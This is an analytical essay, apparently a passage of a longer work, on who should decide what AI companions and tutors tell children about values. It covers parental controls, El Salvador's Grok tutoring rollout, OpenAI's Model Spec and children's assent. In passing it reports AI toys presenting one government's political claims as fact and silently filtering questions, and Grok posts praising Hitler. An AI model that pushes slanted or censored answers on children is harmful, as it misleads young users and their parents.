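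The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the CHATBOT Act by voice vote in August 2026, sending it to the full Senate. According to Cruz, the bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

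EFF objects mainly that the CHATBOT Act would impose one model of parenting. Some parents supervise every conversation, others set general rules, and many haven't yet decided what role AI should play at home. The bill would require every covered company to build the same monitoring system and offer it to parents of eight-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds alike. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* likewise objects that the bill would fix one product design in law. EFF also objects to the stricter GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions altogether, partly because it gives parents no choice.

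Supporters can fairly answer that no parent would have to read a transcript, and that the parents of a teenager could decline the family account. But the charge has some force because the bill ties control of the settings to access to the conversations. A mother who trusts her seventeen-year-old and wants to relax the time limit would have to open a family account, which would also let her read everything her child types. She might never look, but her child could not be sure of that. Congress could fix this by letting parents change the settings without seeing the conversations.

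EFF warns that hackers, identity thieves and people suing the family would all want the record, and that the bill does nothing to address this. EFF also calls the record permanent, but the bill as introduced does not say how long conversations must be kept. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that two other privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Public Knowledge, praised a separate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, for requiring companies to design safe products instead of placing the whole burden on parents. This is a serious point for anyone who bases parental authority on the child's interest, because a child whose parents have no time to manage settings needs protection at least as much as any other child.

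### Secrecy and teenagers' privacy

Children and Screens, an American institute that studies digital media and child development, asked its new Evidence Council of nine researchers and clinicians whether people under eighteen should need parental permission to use an AI companion platform. The council voted seven to two in favour of requiring it.

The majority cited the risks of emotional dependency, sexual content, bad advice, less sleep and less time with friends. Several said companies had not yet shown they could protect young users. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, acknowledged that there was little research so far but said parents already sign forms for school trips that are probably less risky. Kelly Brownell of Duke University supported permission but did not want it to become an excuse for companies and governments to do nothing.

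Desmond Patton of the University of Pennsylvania voted against. He argued that cutting off access often leads to secrecy, and that some young people need a private place to take a first step, for instance before coming out as gay. He would let teenagers opt in after a conversation with their parents, with strong default safeguards. Ellen Wartella of Northwestern University objected mainly to the age, and suggested twelve or thirteen. The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the vote, because Wartella seems willing to accept permission for younger children and Patton also wants parents involved.

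Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University expects a permission rule to start a conversation between parent and child, while Patton expects a blanket rule to replace that conversation. The council cites no study that tests which of them is right, so the vote is best read as informed opinion about a precaution. The majority's reasons are almost entirely about the child's safety and development, so they give little support to the idea that parents have their own right to control which values a child hears.

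The worry about secrecy has some basis. Driscoll and colleagues cite research showing that children regularly get around similar restrictions on older technologies. A fourteen-year-old who enters a false birth date may get an adult account that has no safeguards for minors. But some children will get around any rule, and that alone doesn't make the rule useless for the rest.

Medicine gives older teenagers more privacy than the CHATBOT Act would. Allen and colleagues recommend that once clinicians judge a young person mature enough to decide alone, chatbots used to explain treatment should keep what that person tells them confidential on request. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, whom English law presumes capable, would have to agree before their parents could use the system at all. Questions to a companion about pregnancy or sexuality can be just as sensitive as medical ones, although medical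 privacy is a special case because a teenager who fears exposure may avoid treatment.

The research rules also let a review board waive parental permission in cases such as abuse. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would require a company to notify a parent as soon as it knew that a teenager was trying to open an account, with no exception for a dangerous home. A bill based on the child's interest should include one.

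### What 24 parents wanted

Permission means little if parents don't know what they are permitting. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Vosloo and Aptel write that most children using these systems never gave informed consent either, and they want rules that both older children and their parents can understand.

Driscoll and colleagues tried to find out what parents would choose if they saw examples. They had a language model write imaginary exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and asked four parents to help judge which were realistic. They then chose twelve exchanges that looked harmless but had worried some of these parents. Finally, they showed these exchanges to 24 parents of children aged six to eighteen and asked whether anything was wrong, how the chatbot should have replied and what the parents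 would want to know.

In one exchange a child asks, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" Some parents worried about why a child would ask such questions, and most faulted chatbots for missing what the child meant. They wanted a chatbot to ask about unclear intentions, correct misunderstandings, explain its refusals, use age-appropriate language and refer the child to a person when necessary. They also wanted its answers to fit the family's values. Existing controls mostly govern whether, when and where a child can use a chatbot, so they do little of this.

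Most of the parents wanted an alert, such as a text message, when a child raised a sensitive subject. Alerts are narrower than a full record of every conversation, and might suit families who want to know about danger without reading everything. They would still expose a teenager who asked about coming out, if the system counted that as sensitive. The parents also wanted the controls to change with the child's age, which supports EFF's complaint about treating a high-school senior like a young child.

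The study is small, and it records only what parents said they would want after seeing single exchanges. The researchers didn't test whether parents would keep using such controls for months, or ask the children what they would tolerate. They picked exchanges likely to cause concern, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary conversations would worry parents. But the method could improve how companies ask for permission. Before parents agreed to a companion, the company could show them a dozen typical answers to moral questions, including one about eating animals, and ask what they would change. Parents would learn far more from this than from a privacy notice.

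### What the nine-year-old's parents could decide

Suppose the nine-year-old's parents are vegetarians for religious reasons. Months ago they agreed to a notice about data and switched the companion on, which permitted the company to collect their child's words and the child to use the product. When the child asks whether it is wrong to eat animals, the companion says that eating meat is fine. It is hard to say the parents authorized that opinion, since nobody told them that the companion offers opinions on moral questions or gave them a way to refuse.

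If the parents had been able to choose, they might have told the companion to send such questions to them, to explain what different people believe without taking sides, or to give the family's own view. The child's interest is a reason to let parents choose either of the first two options, since they know whether the child is upset and whether a new diet would be a problem. Parents' right to pass on their beliefs also supports a ban on the companion giving contrary opinions, even if those opinions would do the child no harm.

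Telling the companion to argue for vegetarianism is more doubtful. On Brighouse and Swift's account, parents may share their convictions because doing so is part of a close relationship with the child. A companion that argues the parents' case while appearing to be an independent friend is not part of that relationship, and the child cannot tell where the opinion came from. Galston's broader view, which allows parents to choose a religious school, might also allow this, but pupils at a religious school generally know what kind of school they attend. If the companion said "your parents believe this, and here is why", most of the difficulty would disappear.

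The parents might also disagree, for example if they are separated and only the mother is a vegetarian. The CHATBOT Act would let either of them open the family account, and the first to do so might control the settings. One parent's permission is usually enough in research that poses minimal risk. But if each parent has a right to pass on his or her beliefs, registering first does not give one of them a better claim to decide what the companion says about meat. Unless both parents agreed to something else, the companion should describe both views and send the child to talk to them.

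Many parents will never open the settings. The companion will still answer their children's questions, in whatever way the company has chosen.

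## When schools, governments and companies choose the values

The child of vegetarian parents may well go to a school that serves meat and have a teacher who keeps cattle. Parents have always shared influence over their children with other people, and some philosophers think they should share authority too.

### The case for public authority

The political philosopher Amy Gutmann made the best-known argument for this in *Democratic Education* (1987). She argued that children will one day vote on laws that bind their neighbours, so the neighbours have a stake in whether they learn to weigh arguments and live with people who disagree. Gutmann calls the way a society passes on and revises its values "conscious social reproduction", and she would divide authority over it among parents, citizens and professional educators. A child of bigots might never hear the case against bigotry if parents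 had all the authority, but if the state had it all, officials would decide for everyone what a good life is.

Gutmann puts two limits on what a majority may do. Under her principle of nonrepression, neither the state nor any group within it may use education to stifle reasoned discussion of different ideas about how to live. Under her principle of nondiscrimination, they may not deny any educable child an adequate education.

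Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, sets similarly mixed aims for education. Education should develop respect for the child's parents and for the child's own language and values, but also for human rights, the national values of the country and civilizations unlike the child's own. It should also prepare the child for responsible life in a free society. Article 29 therefore doesn't support parents who insist that a school teach only what the home teaches, or a government that ignores the home.

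Public authorities are also easier to hold to account than companies. A school board usually meets in public, anyone can read its textbooks, and voters can remove its members at the next election, which they can't do to the engineer who writes a companion's instructions.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", in whatever mould pleased those in power. He wanted the state to ensure that children were educated but not to run most schools. Elections do not fully remove this danger, because a majority can vote for a curriculum that belittles a minority. *Mahmoud v. Taylor* gives religious parents in the United States some protection against this, but other parents have less.

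The argument that some children need to hear views from outside the home is harder to dismiss, but it supports schooling that presents several views. A child from a strict family gains much less from swapping the family's single view for the government's. Some of the benefit also comes from classmates who argue back and have different home lives, which an AI tutor that talks with each child separately doesn't provide.

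### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025 the government of El Salvador announced an agreement with xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, to provide AI tutoring nationwide. The chatbot Grok is to reach more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. xAI promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each student's pace, preferences and mastery. The partners also said they would produce datasets and methods to guide the use of AI in classrooms elsewhere. Critics of AI companions have to make the case that children are taking part in an experiment, but President Nayib Bukele proudly made the comparison himself when he described his country as "a testbed for innovation".

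The government and the company share control over what the tutor tells a student. The education ministry writes the curriculum. According to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*, the ministry plans to replace "outdated curricula", hand out six million new textbooks and train 46,000 teachers, and students will use the new resources on government-issued devices. NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025) reports that the reform also emphasizes discipline and courtesy and bans "inclusive language", meaning gender-neutral forms of Spanish.

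xAI supplies the model, which matters most when a student asks something the curriculum does not cover. In the longer Spanish announcement that Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* carries, the partners present Grok as a system that puts objectivity and truth first. They also say that they will establish frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, so these were apparently still to come when they signed. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) notes that xAI did not explain the technical details.

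Grok's history was a reason to want the safeguards in place first. Newsday reports that earlier in 2025 xAI took down posts in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler, and NDTV reports that French authorities were investigating the chatbot over a post about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. These were posts on a social network, and a school version could have much tighter rules. But xAI blamed the Hitler posts on an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. A later update could make a tutor behave rather differently from the version a ministry approved, unless the ministry's contract lets it test every change.

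Neither xAI's announcement nor the Spanish version mentions parental permission or a way for a family to opt out. Article 5 of El Salvador's AI law (Government of El Salvador, 2025) includes informed consent and data minimization among the principles that activities under the law must respect, but it does not specify who consents for a child or what happens to a student whose parents refuse. A family could in theory choose a private school, but many Salvadoran families cannot afford one.

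### How far the rollout has got

In April 2026 the agreement was still mostly a plan. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) described the Grok programme as "expected to reach" its 5,000 schools. A month earlier the World Bank (2026) had approved a $501 million loan for a wider reform of teaching in grades 2 to 11, which the education ministry will run until 2031. The bank's announcement mentions AI but not Grok.

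By late August, Musk was writing that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that he would have great news within a week, as Martínez (2026) reports in *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*. The news was a set of scores from PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for individual schools. Students at 171 public schools with AI tutors had taken the test, according to Minero (2026) in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. Bukele compared their results in reading, mathematics and science with the averages for Germany and Sweden. He said more than 1,000 schools had joined and every public school would follow within eighteen months.

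The scores are weak evidence about Grok. Minero describes a pilot of just over a year, so it seems to have started before the agreement with xAI. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) dates the reform's first ten schools to 2024. The tools also come from several developers. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs alongside Grok. It also reports that Bukele himself warned against crediting the results to AI tutors alone, because the schools also received teacher training, equipment and better connections.

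Bukele also conceded, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), that the government chose the 171 schools for their suitable buildings, internet access, and staff and families willing to try the new model, rather than at random. Only 1,198 students took the test, about seven per school. In El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (2026), he accepts that the expansion may not reproduce the results and promises to look for the reasons if it doesn't. But he plans to use national assessments to judge whether the pilot's improvements are spreading, and scores in reading, mathematics and science would not measure whether a tutor had changed what students think is right.

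About a fifth of the promised schools had AI tools by the autumn of 2026, but reports on the expansion do not separate schools using Grok from those using other tools. Bukele's new deadline is in early 2028, a few months after the original agreement's two-year period ends.

### Whether Salvadoran voters could object

Bukele is popular and won re-election in 2024 by a huge margin, so his government can claim a mandate for school reform. Gutmann's argument also requires that citizens be able to find out what schools teach and organize against it. In its *World Report 2026*, Human Rights Watch describes a new foreign agents law that taxes foreign funding at 30 percent and lets officials fine or close organizations that fail to register. The human rights group Cristosal shut its Salvadoran offices in July 2025, citing "escalating repression". The legislature, which Bukele's party controls, abolished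 limits on presidential re-election the same month.

A fifteen-year-old in El Salvador whose brother was arrested under the state of emergency, in force since 2022, might ask the school's tutor whether the arrests are fair. The ministry has an interest in the answer, and xAI has an interest in keeping the ministry as a customer. A human teacher might also avoid the question, but teachers would each decide how to handle it, while a single instruction to the tutor could determine the response for every student in the country. If the tutor may only praise the policy or change the subject, the government is violating the principle of nonrepression, even if the tutor teaches other subjects well. There is no public evidence that Grok has such an instruction, but Salvadoran parents would need a way to check.

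### What American schools may ask and what they may teach

The US Congress has given parents more say over what schools ask children than over what schools tell them. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) covers questions that would reveal a student's sexual attitudes, mental health problems or illegal behaviour, among other subjects. It also covers questions about the religious and political beliefs of students or their parents.

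| What the school does | What the PPRA gives parents |
|---|---|
| Requires students to take a survey, funded by the US Department of Education, that would reveal such information | The school needs a parent's written permission first |
| Gives another survey on these subjects while receiving the department's funds | Notice and a chance to opt the child out |
| Uses a lesson or an AI tutor to promote a view on one of these subjects | A right to inspect the instructional material on request |

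Under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), a school may need parents' permission to ask a nine-year-old whether the family avoids meat for religious reasons, but not to teach the child that eating meat is wrong. State laws and the Constitution may give some parents the right to opt out of such lessons, but the PPRA does not.

Surveys and lessons are treated differently because a survey about religion takes private information from a family, whereas teaching is what schools are for. Almost any history or literature lesson could shift a student's beliefs, and collecting written permission for each one would take up much of a teacher's year.

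Earlier versions of the law came closer to covering influence. In 1974 Congress let parents inspect the materials in federally funded projects that developed "new or unproven teaching methods", a description that fits many AI tutors. From 1978 the law also required permission for psychological "treatment" whose main purpose was to reveal protected information. The Education Department's definition of treatment included planned methods for affecting students' attitudes outside academic instruction. Congress dropped the references to unproven methods and treatment in 1994.

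AI tutors make it harder to distinguish asking from teaching. A tutor may ask a child what she thinks about farm animals to choose its next example, then store her answer. It is unclear whether this counts as a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" under the PPRA, since Congress had questionnaires in mind. The law would be more useful for AI tutors if schools had to treat a tutor's stored profile of a child's beliefs as a survey result, and if the right to inspect material covered the tutor's instructions and a sample of its conversations.

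### How a toy acquires a political opinion

Most AI products for children never come before a ministry or school board. Their developers set the values, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by choosing a model that someone else trained.

Miiloo, the plush toy that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, may be an example of the latter. NBC News tested it in December 2025, and Santa Clara University's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti* quotes the results. The toy was among the top cheap results on Amazon for "AI toy for kids". When reporters asked whether Taiwan was a country, Miiloo "would repeatedly lower its voice" and present its answer as established fact. It also scolded them for asking why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that Chinese censors suppress.

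These were adult reporters looking for problems, and few young children will ask a toy about Taiwan. The tests also don't show where the answer came from. The toy's maker may have written it, or may have bought a Chinese model that already gave it. In the second case, a rule meant for people in China would have reached American children without anyone deciding that it should.

Leaked records from another toy show the process more clearly. The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, analysed questions that testers had put to the Talking Tom AI companion, a talking cat sold in China. Most were harmless, such as how to spell "elephant". But the testers also told several versions of the toy, on different dates, that Xi Jinping was autocratic. In one reply, the toy called the statement "completely wrong", listed Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier.

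The rules affect the toy cat at several stages. Companies in China must file chatbot models with the country's internet regulator, whose safety standards protect "core socialist values". The cat's maker gets its models from West Lake Xinchen, which apparently filed its main model in December 2023. The toymaker then tests the finished product and adjusts it. There also seems to be a filter between the model and the toy's speaker. When a tester said "Taiwanese separatists", the model produced an answer that the toy never spoke. A prompt about Tiananmen got no response, and some other questions, including ones about the war in Ukraine, are marked in the records as not reviewed.

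The filter may matter more for children than the lectures because parents are less likely to notice it. A parent who overhears a toy praising Xi Jinping knows at once that something is odd, but could mistake the toy's silence for a weak battery. When the toy doesn't respond, the child may learn only that some questions get no answer.

Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party have published a letter urging the US Department of Education to warn schools and parents about Chinese-made AI toys. A warning is sensible, but a toy's country of origin is only a rough guide to what it will say. When Common Sense Media tested AI toys including Grem, Bondu and Miko, none of them from Chinese companies, it judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children, although every product had guardrails. The Chinese case is distinctive because a government requires the political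 answers, whereas elsewhere a family that dislikes one company's answers can in principle buy another's product.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers and for disputed questions

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged thirteen to seventeen, after showing the principles to outside experts such as the American Psychological Association. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes the approach as prevention, transparency and early intervention. Under the principles, models should put safety ahead of a teenager's freedom to explore ideas where the two conflict, and take particular care over dangers such as self-harm, sexual role-play and eating disorders. The principles are less relevant to a teenager who calmly asks whether to become a vegetarian, and they do not cover children under thirteen.

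OpenAI's guidance on disputed questions has changed several times. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version, from 2024, which included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one of the company's examples, the assistant tells a user that the Earth is round, the user insists that it is flat, and the assistant is supposed to let the matter drop. That may be polite to an adult, but it would be a poor way to teach a child geography. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the later defaults, which include taking an objective point of view and being willing to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

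In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and an instruction is usually the clearest sign of what a person wants. This works less well when the person is a child. A nine-year-old who types "tell me what you really think" has given a clear instruction, but the parents who bought the product might have wanted the opposite and had no chance to say so.

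In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that its models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users. It argues that if it trained them to obey only when obedience seemed good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry for a company with more than a billion users. But parents are part of the chain only if they are the users or if a developer gives them settings. When a child asks a question, often no one else has given the model instructions about values, so the company's default determines the answer.

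### Whether a chatbot can avoid taking sides

Developers can fairly reply that they cannot avoid choosing values. If the companion says that eating animals is wrong, or that it is fine, it takes a side. If it says that people disagree, it treats eating meat as a matter of opinion, which a committed vegetarian might find as offensive as treating theft that way. Refusing to answer suggests that the subject is shameful or dangerous. Even "ask your parents" implies that parents are the right authority on morals.

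The reply is correct, but it is a weaker excuse than it appears, because some answers leave a child much freer to think than others. Miiloo could have said that Taiwan has its own government and elections, that China's government claims the island, and that most countries have no formal diplomatic relations with it. Officials in Beijing and Taipei might both dislike that answer, but a child who heard it could go on thinking about the question. Even if a company cannot be perfectly neutral, it can avoid pressing its view, repeating it night after night, or presenting it as a friend's advice.

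Teachers have argued for decades about which questions to leave open. One test is whether many people disagree. In a 2008 article, the philosopher of education Michael Hand defends a different test, which is whether people can hold opposing views without being unreasonable. The shape of the Earth fails Hand's test even though some people dispute it. The ethics of eating meat probably passes, although some philosophers think the case against factory farming is close to conclusive. Whether it is all right to bully a classmate fails, so a tutor should answer no. Hand's test is better for a tutor, because under the first test a fact would be treated as an opinion whenever enough people disputed it, but somebody at the company still has to decide what is reasonable.

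On disputed subjects, Mill wanted public examinations to test whether students knew that certain people held an opinion, and on what grounds, but not whether they agreed with it. A tutor could follow the same rule by explaining why some people give up meat and why others don't, then checking that the child understood both. This is harder than it looks, because the order, length and vividness of the two explanations can favour one side. The announcement in El Salvador described Grok as objective, and a ministry could test that claim by putting the same few hundred disputed questions to each new version and publishing the answers.

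Disclosure is easier than neutrality and complements it. Because OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, outsiders can criticize them and compare them with what ChatGPT does. The public learned about Talking Tom's political testing only because someone obtained the records. But few parents will read a document as long as the Model Spec, and a nine-year-old won't read any of it. A short label could help more, for example one showing whether the product gives opinions on religion, politics and moral questions, who wrote the rules and when they last changed. Disclosure would not make a slanted answer acceptable.

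Letting parents set the values is most appealing at home, where vegetarian and cattle-ranching families would each get the answers they want. In a school, it would allow an AI tutor to tailor every child's lessons to the family's beliefs, which a teacher with thirty students could never do. Some parents would welcome that, but on Gutmann's view it would defeat much of the purpose of public schooling, because each child would hear the family's opinions repeated in the classroom. In either setting, a company would still have to decide how to respond to parents who wanted the product to teach contempt for their neighbours, and any limit it set would reflect its own values.

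### What a school or a company could tell the nine-year-old

Suppose an elected school board adopts a unit on food and farming that uses an AI tutor. The board has good authority to teach where meat comes from, what farms do for the local economy and why some religions and philosophers reject meat. Children from ranching families and children from vegetarian families would both hear arguments they might not hear at home. The board's authority is much weaker if it instructs the tutor to persuade children of either side. The board should publish its instructions to the tutor and let parents see the conversations from a trial lesson. It should also bring the children together afterwards to talk about what they think, because a tutor can't replace that discussion.

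This authority does not extend to an AI companion that a child uses at home. A government can ban a dangerous product or require a label. But if it dictates what a private companion must say about meat, as a country with a large beef industry might be tempted to, it is doing the same thing as Chinese regulators who dictate what chatbots say about Taiwan, even if its opinion is kinder.

The company has less authority than the school. Nobody elected it, and selling a toy does not make it one of the child's educators. It still has to choose a default, because the child has asked and the parents have left the settings alone. A modest default is the most defensible. The companion could say that people disagree, give a main reason on each side in words a nine-year-old can follow, and suggest asking the family what they think. It should not bring the subject up again unless the child does, and it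 should not favour an answer because a restaurant chain has paid for it.

A nine-year-old may not be satisfied with this, and many children would ask, "But what do *you* think?" The companion could truthfully explain that it is a computer program and that a company decides how it answers such questions. The child might still want an opinion, or might want to stop talking about animals.

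## What a child can agree to, and from what age

If a nine-year-old tells an AI companion to stop talking about animals, it should stop. Few people would disagree, but it is harder to explain why, because the child may not understand what the companion is doing, the parents may want the conversation to continue, and adults give children spelling tests without asking whether they agree. Bioethicists mostly accept that a child's own agreement or refusal should carry some weight alongside the parents' permission. They disagree about why, and therefore about which children to ask, how much a child must understand, and what should happen when a child refuses.

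### Four reasons to ask

One reason to ask for children's assent is that they gradually become able to run their own lives. In *Assent in paediatric research* (2006), the bioethicist David Wendler argues that assent matters because adults should let children make the decisions they are capable of making. On this view, a child can assent only if they understand the study, which Wendler thinks most children can do by about fourteen. He would use that age as the threshold until researchers can test each child's understanding. Researchers would not need a nine-year-old's agreement, but they would have to respect a sustained objection.

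Sibley, Pollard and colleagues argue in *Developing a new justification for assent* (2016) that the idea of respecting "partial autonomy" is confused. If a child's choice is autonomous, researchers should respect it fully and ask for consent. If it isn't, autonomy gives them no reason to defer to it. Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki report in *Child's assent in research* (2014) that Paul Baines would abandon assent altogether on similar grounds.

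Parents can give a ten-year-old's wish to change schools real weight without letting it settle the matter. *Children and bioethics* (Spriggs, 2023) describes a similar view from Navin and Wasserman. They hold that a child's preference about treatment always has some moral weight, and that adults who rightly override it still owe the child an apology or an expression of regret.

Sibley and colleagues base assent mainly on the child's moral worth, which doesn't depend on autonomy. A researcher who talks only to the parents treats the child rather like an object. On this account, it matters most that adults ask the child and listen, so the child has no test to pass, and adults should involve any child who can take a meaningful part in the conversation. Sibley and colleagues give less weight to the child's answer, and they can imagine cases in which adults may keep trying to persuade a child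 who has refused.

They also value assent as practice in making decisions. Parents are mainly responsible for teaching this, so researchers should fit in with the way a family already handles choices. Spriggs thinks experimental procedures are an odd place to practise, since children have less fraught ways to learn. Children can likewise learn to make choices by picking library books, without an AI companion. But today's children will probably deal with persuasive machines all their lives, and picking library books may not teach them to refuse one.

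The last reason to ask children is to protect them from distress, which requires them to understand much less. *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* (2019) concerns children who can have opinions about a study but can't understand it well enough to decide. It argues that researchers should not offer these children a choice, but should get each child to confirm that they don't object. A four-year-old can usually answer a question such as "Is it all right if we start?"

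Birchley (2022), in *Anything Goes?*, counts at least five claims that people make for assent, and a company could choose whichever requires the least of it. One claim is that assent helps research that will benefit children as a group. Birchley notes that this can reduce the protection of the individual child. An AI company might similarly argue that a child's agreement lets it collect the data it needs to build better products for children.

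The reasons are compatible if each supports a different practice. Children's moral worth is a good reason to involve every child who can talk about the companion, and protecting children from distress is a good reason to take their objections seriously at any age. A child's yes should carry more weight as the child's autonomy develops.

### Freedom of thought and evolving capacities

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child does not set an age at which a child can consent. Article 12 gives a child who can form views "the right to express those views freely in all matters affecting the child", and adults must give those views due weight in accordance with the child's age and maturity. This is a right to be heard, not a right to decide.

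Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects parents' right to guide their children in line with the child's evolving capacities. Article 14 recognizes the child's own freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets parents direct the child in exercising it under the same condition. These articles only partly support parents who base their authority on their own right to pass on beliefs. Parents may teach a five-year-old that eating meat is wrong, but by fifteen the child has a strong claim to read the other side and reach a different conclusion.

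The Convention leaves the details to others, who have been slow to supply them. *Children and the Data Cycle* (2017), a paper on children's rights and big data, calls for a spectrum instead of a single line between child and adult, and concludes that existing laws need much more nuance about children's evolving capacities. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) says children should help decide how companies design and govern AI systems, in ways that are "meaningful, not symbolic". A company could start by having nine-year-olds test the wording of its request for assent.

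### How researchers ask in practice

Researchers have sought children's assent for decades, but they set different minimum ages and often don't report their methods. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 79 studies that enrolled children and described seeking assent. Only 28 set a minimum age, which ranged from 5 to 13, and only 14% of those 28 gave a reason for it. Researchers did not say how they had obtained assent in 33 of the studies, and they reported what kind of information they had given the children in only 13.

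Of the 79 studies, 14 reported how many children agreed or gave enough information to work it out. The median assent rate in those 14 was 89%, with a range from 32% to 100%. A high rate could mean that the children were happy to take part or that they didn't feel able to refuse. In one study, 14 of 84 potential participants did not give assent and the researchers left them out, so at least some children say no when they have the chance.

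Researchers sometimes do not ask children whether they agree to take part in a study. Waligora and colleagues describe the Polish part of GABRIEL, a large study of the genetics of asthma, in which nurses took blood samples and nasal swabs from children at school. The researchers told the children about the study, but the protocol did not require their assent. Of the 706 children aged six to fourteen who later answered a questionnaire about the study, 42% said that nobody had asked their opinion. Waligora and colleagues suspect that busy researchers skip vague requirements. They recommend asking all children from the age they start school, about five to seven, because a clear rule is harder to ignore than advice to judge each child individually.

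A child's signature on a form is weak evidence that the child has agreed. *Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes work with more than 600 British children and teenagers on games about everyday legal problems. At first the researchers asked children of all ages to sign a form. The children were excited about the activities and impatient with the paperwork, and they signed without question. For children under thirteen, the researchers then replaced the form with an "assent mat", a set of illustrated cards that they went through at the start of every session. The cards prompted questions such as "Are you happy to be here?" and reminded the children that they could stop.

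The pause helped. One child said yes, then remembered an unfinished letter to a pen pal, went back to class and rejoined the following week. But in one secondary school many of the students said no, because they didn't want to miss PE or art, and their teacher told them they had to take part. The researchers could not change the teacher's mind, so they left all of the group's work out of their data. A company whose tutor is compulsory in a school could do the same with the conversations of students who object.

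### What tests of competence show

The best-known attempt to find the age at which children can decide for themselves is a Dutch study by Hein, Troost and colleagues, *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014). They tested 161 patients aged six to eighteen who were eligible for real medical studies, using an adapted structured interview that measures whether a person can understand the information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason about it and express a choice. Experts separately assessed each child and judged 54 incompetent, compared with 61 based on the interview.

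| Age | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 9.6 years | Competence unlikely; 90% of the children the interview classed as competent were older than this |
| 10.4 years | Best single dividing line; it put 81% of the competent and 84% of the incompetent children on the correct side |
| Over 11.2 years | Competence probable; 90% of the children the interview classed as incompetent were younger than this |

These thresholds are less exact than their decimals suggest. A rule that ignored every child under 9.6 would exclude one in ten competent children. The thresholds also predict results on the interview, which matched the experts' judgment only fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the interview scored 0.78 at predicting the experts' judgment, and age scored 0.90 at predicting the interview's results.

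In a follow-up paper, *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) recommend that both the child and the parents consent from when the child is twelve until adulthood, and that children between ten and twelve be assessed individually. They say other researchers need to replicate the result.

Later tests have been small. In *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot with 17 patients deciding about genetic tests for heart disease, experts judged 12 competent, while 16 were competent according to a related interview. The children the experts judged competent were 12.1 years old on average, and the others were 9.3. Cotrim, Granja and colleagues (2021), in *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies*, gave a questionnaire to 52 Portuguese patients aged ten to seventeen who were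 about to have a heart scan. Most understood the information well, though the patients found it harder to grasp that the scan might not establish what was wrong with them. Understanding did not vary significantly with age, which is compatible with the Dutch thresholds because nobody in the sample was under ten.

Whether a child is considered competent can also depend on who judges. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes a study of 12 children aged seven to twelve with attention or behaviour disorders. Their clinicians considered all 12 competent, but the standard interview classed none of them as competent.

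Younger children understand some aspects of a study much better than others. Waligora and colleagues describe an experiment in which most five- and six-year-olds could explain reasonably well what would happen in a study, but only 10% understood its purpose. In another experiment, 64% of children aged six to nine could describe the risks of a medical study and 56% could describe the benefits.

All this evidence is about needles, scans and medicines, and choosing an AI companion is a different kind of decision. Hein, De Vries and colleagues worry that a child might pass the interview but decide based on "immature values" that will later change. This matters little for a blood sample, but a companion may help to change those values. They also say that children make worse decisions when excited or stressed than when calm. A research team can give a family time to think, but a child setting up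 a new companion on a birthday is unlikely to be calm.

Martins, Eler and colleagues (2025), in *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments*, describe a "maturity gap" in teenagers, whose reasoning reaches an acceptable level at around sixteen while their psychosocial maturity is still developing. A fifteen-year-old may understand how an AI companion works and still find it hard to say no for fear of disappointing it.

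### When a no should be final

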